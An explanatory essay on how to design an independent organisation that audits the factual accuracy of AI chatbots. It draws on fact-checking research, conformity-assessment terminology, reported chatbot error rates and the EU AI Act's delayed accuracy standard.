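# How to design an independent body that audits the factual accuracy of AI systems

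## What an AI accuracy auditor is and which institutions it can learn from

An AI accuracy auditor is a permanent organisation, independent of AI developers, that tests the factual reliability of AI products and publishes its findings. Factual reliability is how often a product's checkable statements are correct, properly sourced and stated with appropriate certainty. The auditee is the company whose product is tested. Medicine, manufacturing and journalism already have permanent outside bodies that judge evidence, products and reporting, and an accuracy auditor will face many of the problems these bodies have faced.

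*Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin's article for the British consumer organisation Which?, gives a simple example of the errors at issue. Testers asked ChatGPT how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance", but the yearly allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax authority's rules. A user who believed the £25,000 figure would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

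One bad answer does not show how often such answers occur, and few people are well placed to find out. Users see only their own conversations, and the developer, which sees far more than anyone else, also sells the product and chooses what to release. Outsiders can ask the product a set of questions and count the errors, as several did before the US midterm elections of November 2026. A consultancy working for a nonprofit tested seven chatbots and found that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the broadcaster NPR. Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten; OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) reported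 a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides with error rates as high as 48%. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) described a Washington Post investigation that found fictional races and wrong congressional districts.

The two percentages are compatible because the lower one is an average across seven products answering procedural questions, while the higher one is a worst case for whole voter guides. But a voter cannot tell from them how far to trust any one chatbot on elections, and nobody is responsible for reconciling them.

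### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification and accreditation

Writers on AI oversight often use these words loosely. Most of them have fixed meanings in manufacturing and trade, set out in *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Questions about savings can show how the five differ.

Evaluation is the broadest term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any activity that measures or analyses properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. For example, a tester who asks a chatbot 500 questions about ISAs and finds 40 wrong answers has carried out an evaluation. The result is an error rate of 8%, without a judgement on whether that is good enough.

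Verification means checking whether a claim is true. If the developer advertises that its chatbot gets 95% of savings questions right, a tester can verify that figure, which in this example turns out to be false.

ISO/IEC define an audit as gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to see how far an object meets stated requirements, and they add that someone must define those requirements before the audit starts. For the chatbot, the requirements might be that no more than 5% of its answers to savings questions are wrong and that the company corrects any error users report by a set deadline. The auditor would then look at the company's correction records as well as the 500 answers.

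Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product has met the requirements. In accreditation, an authoritative body examines the tester or certifier and attests that it is competent and impartial. A laboratory's accreditation covers only the laboratory itself, so a chatbot it tests may still perform very badly.

An organisation can do some of these jobs without doing the others. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) point out that testing produces information but includes no attestation, so a body could publish error rates for years without certifying anything. Whether it would then count as an auditor depends on the definition. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep access to non-public information, which would exclude a body that tests public chatbots from the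 outside. The ISO/IEC definition has no such condition. It suits factual reliability better, since the answers a product gives the public are visible from outside, but under it an organisation without a written accuracy standard is evaluating rather than auditing.

### First, second and third parties

The same vocabulary classifies checkers by their relation to the product. A first party provides the product or works under the provider's control, even as a consultant. A second party has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. So whether evaluators who sit inside an AI company, as Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in September 2026, are outsiders depends on who controls them, not who employs them.

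ISO/IEC name consumer advocacy organisations and consumer-protection regulators as examples of second parties, so by their definition the Which? test was second-party work. The label matters little for testing, but only third parties certify or accredit, according to the reference site Standards Portal. Campaigners for AI audits often use "third party" differently. Deb Raji, whose proposal opens the history below, had in mind independent groups that often represent the people an algorithm has harmed. An accuracy auditor that presents itself as an advocate for chatbot users would be a third party in Raji's sense but a second party in ISO's. Here "third party" means someone who neither makes nor buys the product and has no stake in the result.

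ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A fierce critic of a company, for example, may be independent of it but not impartial.

### What a standing body adds to a single study

The clearest benefit is repeated measurement. NewsGuard, a company founded in 2018 that rates the reliability of news sources, tests ten leading chatbots with false news stories and records whether they repeat, debunk or decline to discuss them. Euronews (2025) describes a case in which six chatbots repeated as fact a fabricated report that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The report included AI-generated audio, and several of the six chatbots linked to a Russian propaganda network as their source.

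NewsGuard ran its test in August 2024 and again in August 2025, which let it measure a change that a single test would have missed. The Decoder reported that the share of responses with false information rose from 18% to 35% while refusals fell from 31% to zero. If every response either gave false information, refused to answer or debunked the claim, the share of debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among responses that were not refusals, the false share rose less sharply, from about 26% to 35%. The chatbots were therefore answering much more often, and their answers were somewhat less accurate.

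Some errors come and go within days. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks because answers may change from one day to the next. It published the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its chatbot benchmark. Leading developers also release a new model about every two months, according to a count cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), so a careful study may describe a product that its maker has already replaced.

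A permanent body also keeps its old questions, answers and corrections, so it can tell a real change in a product from a change in its own method. It has a reputation to protect, because it must face the same companies and readers next year with last year's mistakes on record, while researchers who publish a single study can move on to another subject. However, a permanent body has salaries to pay, so others can put pressure on it by threatening its income.

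### Institutions that do parts of the job

Fact-checking networks are associations that admit fact-checking organisations after assessing them against a code. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) works worldwide, and the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) works in Europe. Members publish verdicts on public claims along with the evidence, and the networks vouch for the members' fairness, openness about funding and willingness to correct mistakes. Readers rely on the networks, and so have social media companies that needed to choose fact-checkers without assessing each one themselves. Like an accuracy auditor, fact-checkers decide whether a statement is true and defend that decision in public. But they pick claims that look doubtful or important, so even sound verdicts cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

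Evidence synthesis means finding, appraising and combining all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance. Its best-known organisation is Cochrane, founded in 1993, which reviews medical treatments. Before collecting evidence, a Cochrane team publishes a protocol that sets out its question, its rules for including studies and its methods. Doctors and the writers of clinical guidelines rely on the resulting reviews. An accuracy auditor does similar work when it builds its answer key, the set of reference answers it uses to grade a chatbot. Publishing a protocol first is a good defence against the suspicion that the auditor chose its method to suit a conclusion. The weak point is speed, because a full review can easily take a year, and a chatbot's maker may replace the model several times in that period.

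Standards bodies write agreed technical requirements. At ISO and IEC, national member organisations send experts to technical committees. CEN-CENELEC does comparable work for Europe, and NIST develops guidance and measurement methods in the United States. Manufacturers, buyers, regulators and laboratories use the results. Carnahan and Phelps recommend standards that describe performance. For example, a rule that a water pipe must withstand a given pressure, rather than be made of copper, leaves the maker free to choose the material. An accuracy standard could likewise limit wrong answers without specifying how a developer must build its model. Writing a standard is a separate job from applying it, and accreditation bodies check whether those who apply standards are fit to do so.

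AI evaluation institutes test AI models or set out how others should test them. Some are public, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and others are nonprofits, such as METR. Governments and AI developers use their findings. Brundage and colleagues note that pre-release tests by AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then fixed. The institutes' daily work is the closest to an accuracy auditor's, because they run many tests on changing systems, but they mainly study dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

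Independent verification organisations, or IVOs, are the newest type and exist largely in bills and recent laws. Kalkar and colleagues describe an IVO as a licensed, expert-led outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Its finding applies only to the exact product, version, settings and uses it examined, called the evaluation boundary, and not to a whole brand or family of models. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide what consequences the finding has. Kalkar and colleagues also want different bodies to write the rules, apply them, license the evaluators and handle the money. An accuracy auditor that wrote its own standard, ran its own tests and ruled on complaints against itself would break that principle. A small new organisation may have to do all three at first, but it should decide which of these jobs it will later hand over.

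### Capture

All of these institutions can fail through capture, which means they gradually come to serve those they should judge, or a funder, a government or a school of thought. This can happen without a bribe and without anyone noticing.

An auditor can be compromised through money, people, information or politics. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps with the staff of the companies they judge, and the same paper quotes critics who fear a "monoculture" of ideas about risk. Less obviously, an auditor that sees only what the audited company chooses to show can follow every rule and still mislead the public. Finally, whoever appoints an auditor's head or sets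 its budget can influence its findings.

An accuracy auditor relies less for information on the developer it audits than a body testing for, say, hacking ability does, because it can use the public product like any customer. It is also more open to political pressure, because governments and parties dispute some of the facts it has to grade.

### What exists now

One-off studies are the most common form of outside accuracy test. Besides the Which? and election tests, they include a large study of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, and a benchmark from the Open Data Institute (ODI) in London. The ODI generated more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from the British government's website and used them to test 11 models for correctness, wordiness and how often they declined to answer. Commercial trackers such as NewsGuard repeat their tests, but they decide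 what to track and also sell data and tools to businesses. The safety institutes occasionally study accuracy. For example, AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports an experiment on whether using AI to look up political information changed what people in the UK knew about key issues.

Full Fact's benchmark is the nearest thing to a standing accuracy auditor. In August 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported a trial in which several chatbots gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, even though the charity had already written about them. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in that trial. In it, the charity promises to publish all benchmark results in full and lists five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. For the first report, in October, staff hand-marked repeated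 answers to 22 questions. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, and several presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

This work is careful but small. Twenty-two questions about one country are too narrow a sample to estimate a general error rate, and Full Fact has announced a year of reports, not a permanent institution. The civic responsibility criterion also covers whether an answer is balanced, and judgments of balance are harder to defend than judgments of accuracy.

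### From Raji's oversight board to the IVO debate

Early proposals for outside AI audits addressed harms other than false answers. In 2021 Raji, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was concerned with cases such as a man's arrest after a facial recognition error. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) presents her plan: a national system for reporting incidents, so that auditors would know where to look first; an independent board to certify auditors, set audit standards and oversee the process; and a legal right for certified auditors to access data. The right of access mattered because some companies had used anti-hacking laws against outsiders who examined their systems.

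*Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (March 2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, called independent audits "central to any accountability structure" and proposed certifying auditors. It also conceded that AI auditing was still immature and that requiring audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible. *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024), from IPIE, an international panel of scientists, announced a global framework and called for independent auditors, full access to models and data, and public findings. It also called for audits to cover the whole supply chain, back to the mining of rare earths. Doing all of this would leave an accuracy auditor little time to check AI systems' answers.

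By January 2026 attention had moved to the most capable models. Brundage, who works at the auditing institute AVERI, and colleagues proposed auditing whole companies for safety and security, with a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" similar to Raji's board. They list false medical information as one example of a system failure. Several US states passed laws on outside assessors during the year, and in September the largest developers promised to admit evaluators. According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there was now broad agreement on independent auditors, who should not be embedded in the companies.

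Kalkar and colleagues argue that this debate has focused too early on frontier developers and catastrophic risks, and that independent verification organizations (IVOs) should also examine everyday products in the settings where people use them. None of the eight US laws and bills they list focuses on factual accuracy.

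## Deciding which claims and products to judge

No law specifies what an accuracy auditor must judge, so its founders have to decide and write their decision into a mandate. Most later choices depend on this one. An auditor that checks drug doses needs pharmacists and a good reference book, while one that rules on whether a war is a genocide needs international lawyers and strong protection from governments.

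### Truthfulness, honesty and negligence

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest proposal for judging AI statements. It distinguishes truthful systems, which state only what is true, from honest ones, which state only what they believe. If a chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a checker can show that the answer is untruthful by consulting an atlas. To show that it is dishonest, the checker would have to find out what the chatbot believed, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. A developer could also get around an honesty rule by training a system to believe a convenient falsehood.

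Evans and colleagues deliberately keep their standard narrow. They would like AI systems to be clear and never to mislead with true statements, but think such requirements are too vague to enforce fairly. A chatbot could therefore describe a drug's benefits correctly, leave out its risks and still pass. They hope users would uncover such omissions by asking follow-up questions, such as whether an independent expert would find the answer misleading.

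No system can avoid every error, so they would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. For example, an AI system that sells hats might state that they block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one type, UVB. The statement is negligent if nearly all similar systems would give a more accurate answer or reply "I don't know". Comparing the system with others prevents a company from excusing its errors by using a weak model, but it doesn't catch a mistake that the whole industry makes.

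An accuracy auditor should count every error, whether or not it resulted from negligence. A patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice is just as badly off if rival chatbots would have given the same advice. Negligence is still useful for assigning blame, so the auditor can publish how many of the tested products made each error and let regulators and courts decide who was negligent.

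Evans and colleagues describe certification bodies, which would test a system before release, and adjudication bodies, which would rule on statements that people report afterwards. Certification can stop a bad product early, but test conversations may differ from real ones, and a developer could submit one system and release another. Adjudication deals with real conversations but misses errors that nobody notices. A new auditor could instead test public products after release, to be sure it is testing what people actually use. It could write its own questions and use complaints to find topics.

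Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for propaganda or censorship. This danger has become more concrete since governments began to define truthful AI themselves. Even without capture, an official view of the truth could become so fixed that new evidence no longer changed it. They therefore want judges to treat many rulings as provisional, rely little on precedent and concentrate on egregious untruths. They would even let a chatbot say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. That leniency makes sense for a body that can punish, but an auditor that only publishes error rates has less reason for it and could mark the answer wrong.

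### Four classes of claim

Different claims need different tests. Five examples fall into four classes:

| Claim | Class | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Settled | Correctness |
| The maximum daily dose of a particular painkiller is a stated amount | Settled | Correctness |
| Masks reduce infection | Evidence-graded | Match between the certainty of the answer and the strength of the evidence |
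| A particular war meets the legal definition of genocide | Contested | Fair and accurate attribution |
| Inflation will fall next year | Out of scope | None |

A claim is settled if nearly everyone who investigates it thoroughly reaches the same conclusion. A claim about a drug dose is settled only if the question names the product, the patient's age and the country, since official guidance can vary with each of these.

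The question of whether masks reduce the spread of respiratory viruses, which a much-misread Cochrane review examined, has no single correct answer. The body should record in its answer key how strong the evidence is for each type of mask and setting. If the trials leave real doubt, a chatbot is wrong to promise that masks protect people and also wrong to call them useless.

The genocide claim applies a legal definition to facts that may be in dispute. An auditor can still check dates, treaty texts and court orders, which are often settled. For the conclusion, it should check only whether the chatbot accurately reports what courts, governments and scholars have said and includes every major position. This is the least reliable of the tests because someone has to decide which positions are major.

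A claim is contested when informed people disagree about it, not merely when powerful people object to it. Evans and colleagues point out that the effect of minimum wages on employment is both scientifically uncertain and politically charged, while evolution is only politically charged. If an auditor called a claim contested whenever a party complained, any party could prevent a factual claim from being judged by complaining about it.

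A new auditor should not judge forecasts, but it can check whether a chatbot correctly reports someone else's, such as a central bank's inflation forecast. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) treats claims about the future as uncheckable, along with opinions, moral and aesthetic values, personal experiences and vague statements. Evans and colleagues think that a judge could compare a weather forecast for next year with past weather, or check whether events that a system calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, but that check takes many forecasts and a long wait.

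### Can anyone judge political facts consistently?

Fact-checkers have long had to decide which claims to judge. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers rate a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and call predictions accurate or inaccurate before the events occur. Uscinski and Butler attributed both practices to a false assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate.

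In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that critics of fact-checking had overgeneralised and had no numbers to support some of their criticisms. Amazeen's study found that fact-checkers were highly consistent. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) answered that shared political biases could explain this agreement just as easily as shared access to the truth.

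Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker had both rated only one statement in ten. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as "Half True". An earlier draft, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Study Confirms Fact-Checkers Are In Fact Bad at Their Jobs*, an article on a partisan site hostile to fact-checkers, puts the overlap at 77 statements, from 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 by the Post.

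Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to find matching claims among 11,639 checks by Snopes and 10,710 by PolitiFact. They found 749 matches, of which 521 had identical ratings. They then examined the other 228 by hand:

- In 98 cases, Snopes had used one of its finer categories, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Satire".
- In 59, the two had focused on different aspects of the claim.
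- In 57, the claims were similar but differed on a key detail.
- In 13, Snopes called a claim unproven and PolitiFact called it false, because they had checked it at different times.
- Only one case was a real contradiction, over whether the politician Ben Carson had meant only illegal immigrants or anyone at all when he proposed stripping people of citizenship for voter fraud.

The count of one contradiction in 749 understates how often the two organisations disagreed. When Lee and colleagues reduced the ratings to real or fake, about a quarter of the pairs differed before the researchers discounted the differences they could explain. Both organisations check mostly false claims, so they would often agree by chance, and the percentages do not correct for that.

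*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) looked at 513 statements by Donald Trump that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. The Washington Post's database of false and misleading claims included 77% of them. The two organisations' severity ratings had a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The study reports almost complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but the Post's database left out statements it judged true, so some disagreements would have looked like gaps in coverage. A smaller comparison, which avoids this problem, found that FactCheck.org had covered 21 of 100 PolitiFact checks and Snopes eight, and that neither disagreed with PolitiFact on whether a statement was true.

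These studies cannot rule out shared bias. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) offer some evidence against it in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. They asked 1,128 Americans to rate the headlines and opening sentences of 207 news articles. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups matched those of three professional fact-checkers about as well as the professionals matched each other. If the professionals agreed only because they shared the same politics, the balanced groups should have matched them less well.

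The evidence supports judging clear factual claims, including political ones, but not fine degrees of falsehood. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that hosts the IFCN, called assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method". An auditor should also grade one claim at a time. Nieminen and Sankari examined a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks and found 279 that gave several claims a single rating, and 92 that rated claims they considered uncheckable.

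Unlike fact-checkers, an accuracy auditor writes its own questions, so it can avoid the deliberate ambiguity of politicians' statements. But it cannot control how a chatbot answers. A reply may contain five claims in one paragraph, two of them vague, so someone has to separate them before grading and keep enough context to preserve their meaning. Each reference answer also needs a date, since a claim can go from unproven to false within days.

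Sorting claims into classes will cause its own disputes. When Nieminen and Sankari independently judged whether the same statements were checkable, their agreement was about 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed much less on why a statement was uncheckable, such as whether it was an opinion or a moral judgement. It is therefore better to use a few broad classes and have two people classify each question separately before anyone sees a chatbot's answer.

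### Choosing questions fairly

An auditor can grade every answer correctly and still mislead people through its choice of questions. In the fact-checks that Lee and colleagues collected, Snopes rated about 29% of claims true or mostly true, compared with 11% for PolitiFact. That gap probably comes more from which claims each organisation chose than from how honest the people they checked were.

An accuracy auditor could adapt the rules that EFCSN's *Code of Standards* sets for member fact-checkers. Members must publish how they select claims and concentrate on matters of public interest. They must judge evidence by the same standards regardless of who made the claim, and they must not focus unduly on one party or side of politics. They must also let the public suggest claims and explain which kinds of claims they cannot check.

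An accuracy auditor should apply equal standards to companies as well as political parties. It should ask every product the same questions and grade the answers by the same rules, whether the product's maker is a large company or a start-up, a donor or a critic.

The rule against undue focus is harder to apply because it can mean checking equal numbers of claims from each side or using the same procedure for both. A fact-checker that insists on equal numbers may make two politicians look equally truthful when one makes far more false claims. Markowitz and colleagues want fact-checkers to use the same procedure for everyone and accept any imbalance that results. An accuracy auditor can aim for both equal numbers and an equal procedure because it is testing the chatbot, not the politicians. It can ask about a similar number of claims that favour each side, match them for difficulty and report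 whether errors tend to help one side. This reduces bias in the selection, but the auditor still needs a sampling method that makes its error rate reflect ordinary use.

### Fixing the evaluation boundary

The mandate must also say what counts as a product. A chatbot combines a developer's model with hidden instructions, a search tool and settings. The same model may run a homework helper and a bank's help desk, each using different documents. Testing the model alone shows little about how accurate either service is, so an auditor for the public should test the finished product.

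Kalkar and colleagues want each verification record to name the version, main components, external tools, permitted uses and intended users, and anything the evaluators left out. For factual reliability, the record should also give the test dates, the language, the country, whether the product was free or paid, and whether search was on. Results with search on and off should be reported separately, because a chatbot with search can find yesterday's election result but can also repeat a propaganda site, as several did in the NewsGuard test.

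When a fact-checking organisation works in several languages, EFCSN asks for evidence that it applies the same standards in each. If the evidence is good enough, assessors examine at least two of the languages. Otherwise, they examine all of them. An auditor could do the same with chatbots, and should never present a result for English as if it also applied to Polish.

The body must not apply a finding about one product to a whole brand, because one brand can cover many products. Suppose a company's paid assistant gets 97% of medical questions right in English with search on. The company could then advertise "97% accuracy" for its free voice assistant, which may use a smaller model and no search. It would be just as unfair to apply a bad result for one outdated product to everything the company sells. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to reassess each new version before applying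 an old finding to it.

A very narrow finding, such as one about a single version of a product, may be of little use because few people know which version they are using and the result may be out of date within months. An auditor can reduce this problem by testing the default settings of the most widely used products, including the free ones, and repeating a core set of questions after each major update. Readers will still generalise from a published figure, so the auditor should put the product and test date next to it rather than in an appendix.

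### A sample mandate

A mandate based on these choices might read:

> The auditor shall test AI products available to the public in this country, using questions of public interest. It shall grade settled claims for correctness, and evidence-graded claims for whether their certainty matches the evidence. It shall grade contested claims only for whether they are attributed accurately and fairly, and shall report those results separately. It shall not grade forecasts, opinions or values. Before each round of tests, it shall publish its method for choosing products and questions, and it shall apply the same standards to every company and political party. Each finding shall name the product, version, settings, language and test dates, and shall apply only to those.

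The clause gives great power to whoever classifies the claims. For instance, a government that disliked a finding on vaccine safety could press the auditor to classify the question as contested, which would remove it from the main error rate. Publishing the reasons for each classification would make such pressure easier to spot but would not prevent it.

"Public interest" is also vague enough to justify almost any choice of questions. EFCSN has the same problem, and requires members to explain their choices if an assessor asks. "Available to the public" covers hundreds of small products but leaves out an AI tool that only hospital staff can use, even though its errors could do more harm. The clause does not cover answers that mislead by omission, except on contested claims, so a chatbot that gave the correct dose of a painkiller but did not mention a dangerous interaction with alcohol would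 get full marks.

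## Writing the accuracy standard

An accuracy auditor's mandate defines which claims it judges, but the auditor also needs an accuracy standard before it can pass or fail a product. The standard sets how many wrong answers are too many, whether a refusal counts as an error, and how to measure wrong answers and refusals. The auditor can adopt a standard from a standards body, write its own, or have a separate board write it.

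### How a standards body works

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, work through the national standards organisations of 34 countries. ISO and IEC follow much the same steps worldwide:

1. Someone proposes a project, and the members decide whether to take it up. For a standard that supports an EU law, the European Commission first sends a formal request.
2. A technical committee gives the project to a working group of experts. One of them, the project editor, looks after the text.
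3. Each national organisation forms a view on the draft, usually in a committee of its own, and sends delegates to the technical committee.
4. The draft goes out for public enquiry, which lasted two months for a cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). Anyone may comment through a national organisation, and the national organisations vote on the draft. The editor proposes a response to each comment, and people who dislike the response can ask the group to reconsider.
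5. The national organisations vote again on the revised text. They aim for consensus, which means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point. It does not require everyone to agree.
6. The national organisations publish the text and sell it. Even a draft can be expensive: DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft on keeping logs from the German standards body, costs at least €90.50.

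A draft standard on quality management at AI companies failed its vote at the fourth step, the enquiry. Too few countries voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The editor proposed responses to the comments, and the group set aside five days in London in March for requests to reconsider those responses. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

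### Who can afford to take part

Companies have no votes of their own in this system, but they can strongly influence the wording. Whoever drafts a clause decides what later comments will be about, and people who attend every meeting can defend a sentence against critics who can't be there. Standards bodies don't pay experts for this work, which can take years. A company that sells AI can treat an engineer's time as a business expense that may spare it a costly requirement later, but a patients' charity has to find the money elsewhere.

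The trade unions made this complaint in slides for a January 2026 seminar held by CEN and CENELEC (2026). They argued that only "professional" standardizers could afford to participate. Votes go through the 34 national organisations, and the unions do not have enough experts to send one to each. They have a formal right to give an opinion on drafts, but they described it as having "limited teeth".

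The EU tries to correct the imbalance with grants. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to ETUC, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. These sums cover work on all kinds of standards, not just AI. Outsiders can still win important positions. Small Business Standards, another EU-funded group, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286.

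People disagree about how far industry dominates the European AI committee, JTC 21. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that technology companies were writing their own rules. The committee's membership list gives only the national organisation that appointed each expert, so the campaigners had to research who the experts represented. Of the 143 participants they identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 2025). Together they made up 55%. Academics accounted for 16% and civil society for 9%, according to the campaigners' questions to the European Commission (2025).

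By contrast, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in the committee's own survey in spring 2025. But only 146 of the 195 eligible people had answered. If these non-industry experts were just over half of the respondents, and all the non-respondents worked for industry, the non-industry share of all 195 would be about 38%.

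The two counts may also differ mainly in how they classify consultants. Without the consultancies, companies held only 38% of the seats in the campaigners' count. Some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the survey, although their clients could include AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients, which would help settle this. Neither count records who wrote the text or attended the meetings, which would be better measures of influence.

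The Commission's main reply is that the work needs technical expertise, much of which is in industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, since they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Consensus also offers some protection, because a single firm cannot force a clause past rival companies and 34 national organisations. The countries do sometimes reject a draft, as they did in the vote on quality management.

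This is a good argument against control by one company, but a weaker one against control by the industry as a whole. Rival chatbot makers compete for customers, but all of them would benefit from a generous limit on wrong answers. Requiring consensus may even help them, because a group that wants a vague clause can hold out until the others accept it just to finish the standard.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open.

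### Managing a process and measuring a product

ISO/IEC 42001, one of the best-known AI standards, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must set objectives, assign responsibilities, assess risks, check its own work and keep improving. An outside body can certify that it does so, following the rules in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate for a product.

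Suppose a company sells local councils a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. It sets a target of 80% correct answers, tests the chatbot every month and records a score of 82%. Its managers review the result, see that most errors concern people with irregular incomes, and schedule a fix for next year. The company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout, even though nearly one answer in five is wrong. The certificate has some value, because a company with good records can trace and correct errors faster, but a council could easily mistake it for a judgement on the chatbot's accuracy.

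The Commission would not accept ISO/IEC 42001 even for the quality management that the AI Act requires. It found that the standard and the Act differ in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. EN 18286 covers that requirement instead, but like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a standard for managing a company.

Standards for product performance are less advanced. ISO/IEC 23282 will set out methods for evaluating systems that process language, and ISO/IEC 25590 will give guidance on the quality of generative AI's output. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both as under development in July. A third project, on how to assess whether an AI system functions correctly, was still a proposal in the spring. These documents could save an auditor a lot of work on methods, but someone would still have to decide what score is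 good enough.

### The missing accuracy standard for the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Their makers must state that level in the instructions for use. The Act gives no figure because the EU has long left such technical details to standards written by private organisations. Once the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers.

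CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission first formally requested the standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. In a newsletter post, Smith blamed a tight timetable, the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and requests for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

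In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked the committee to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. They also cut the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that these changes could undermine consensus. A small group can work faster, but choosing people who are already active favours those who could afford to take part.

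The EU then postponed the high-risk rules themselves through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's original proposal, covered in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), linked the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support tools. It also set final dates, 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, from which the rules would apply even without standards. The link would make companies less likely to have to guess what the law requires, but it would also give any company that dislikes the law a reason to delay the committee's work until the final date. An accuracy auditor should therefore never make the start of its work depend on a standard that the companies it audits help to write.

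In February 2026, the accuracy standard was half of Part 2 of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework", and the working group was about to send its draft to the Commission. By July, Part 2 dealt with transparency, and the list from Luxembourg contained no part on accuracy. Accuracy then returned as Part 4 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project with a start date of 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

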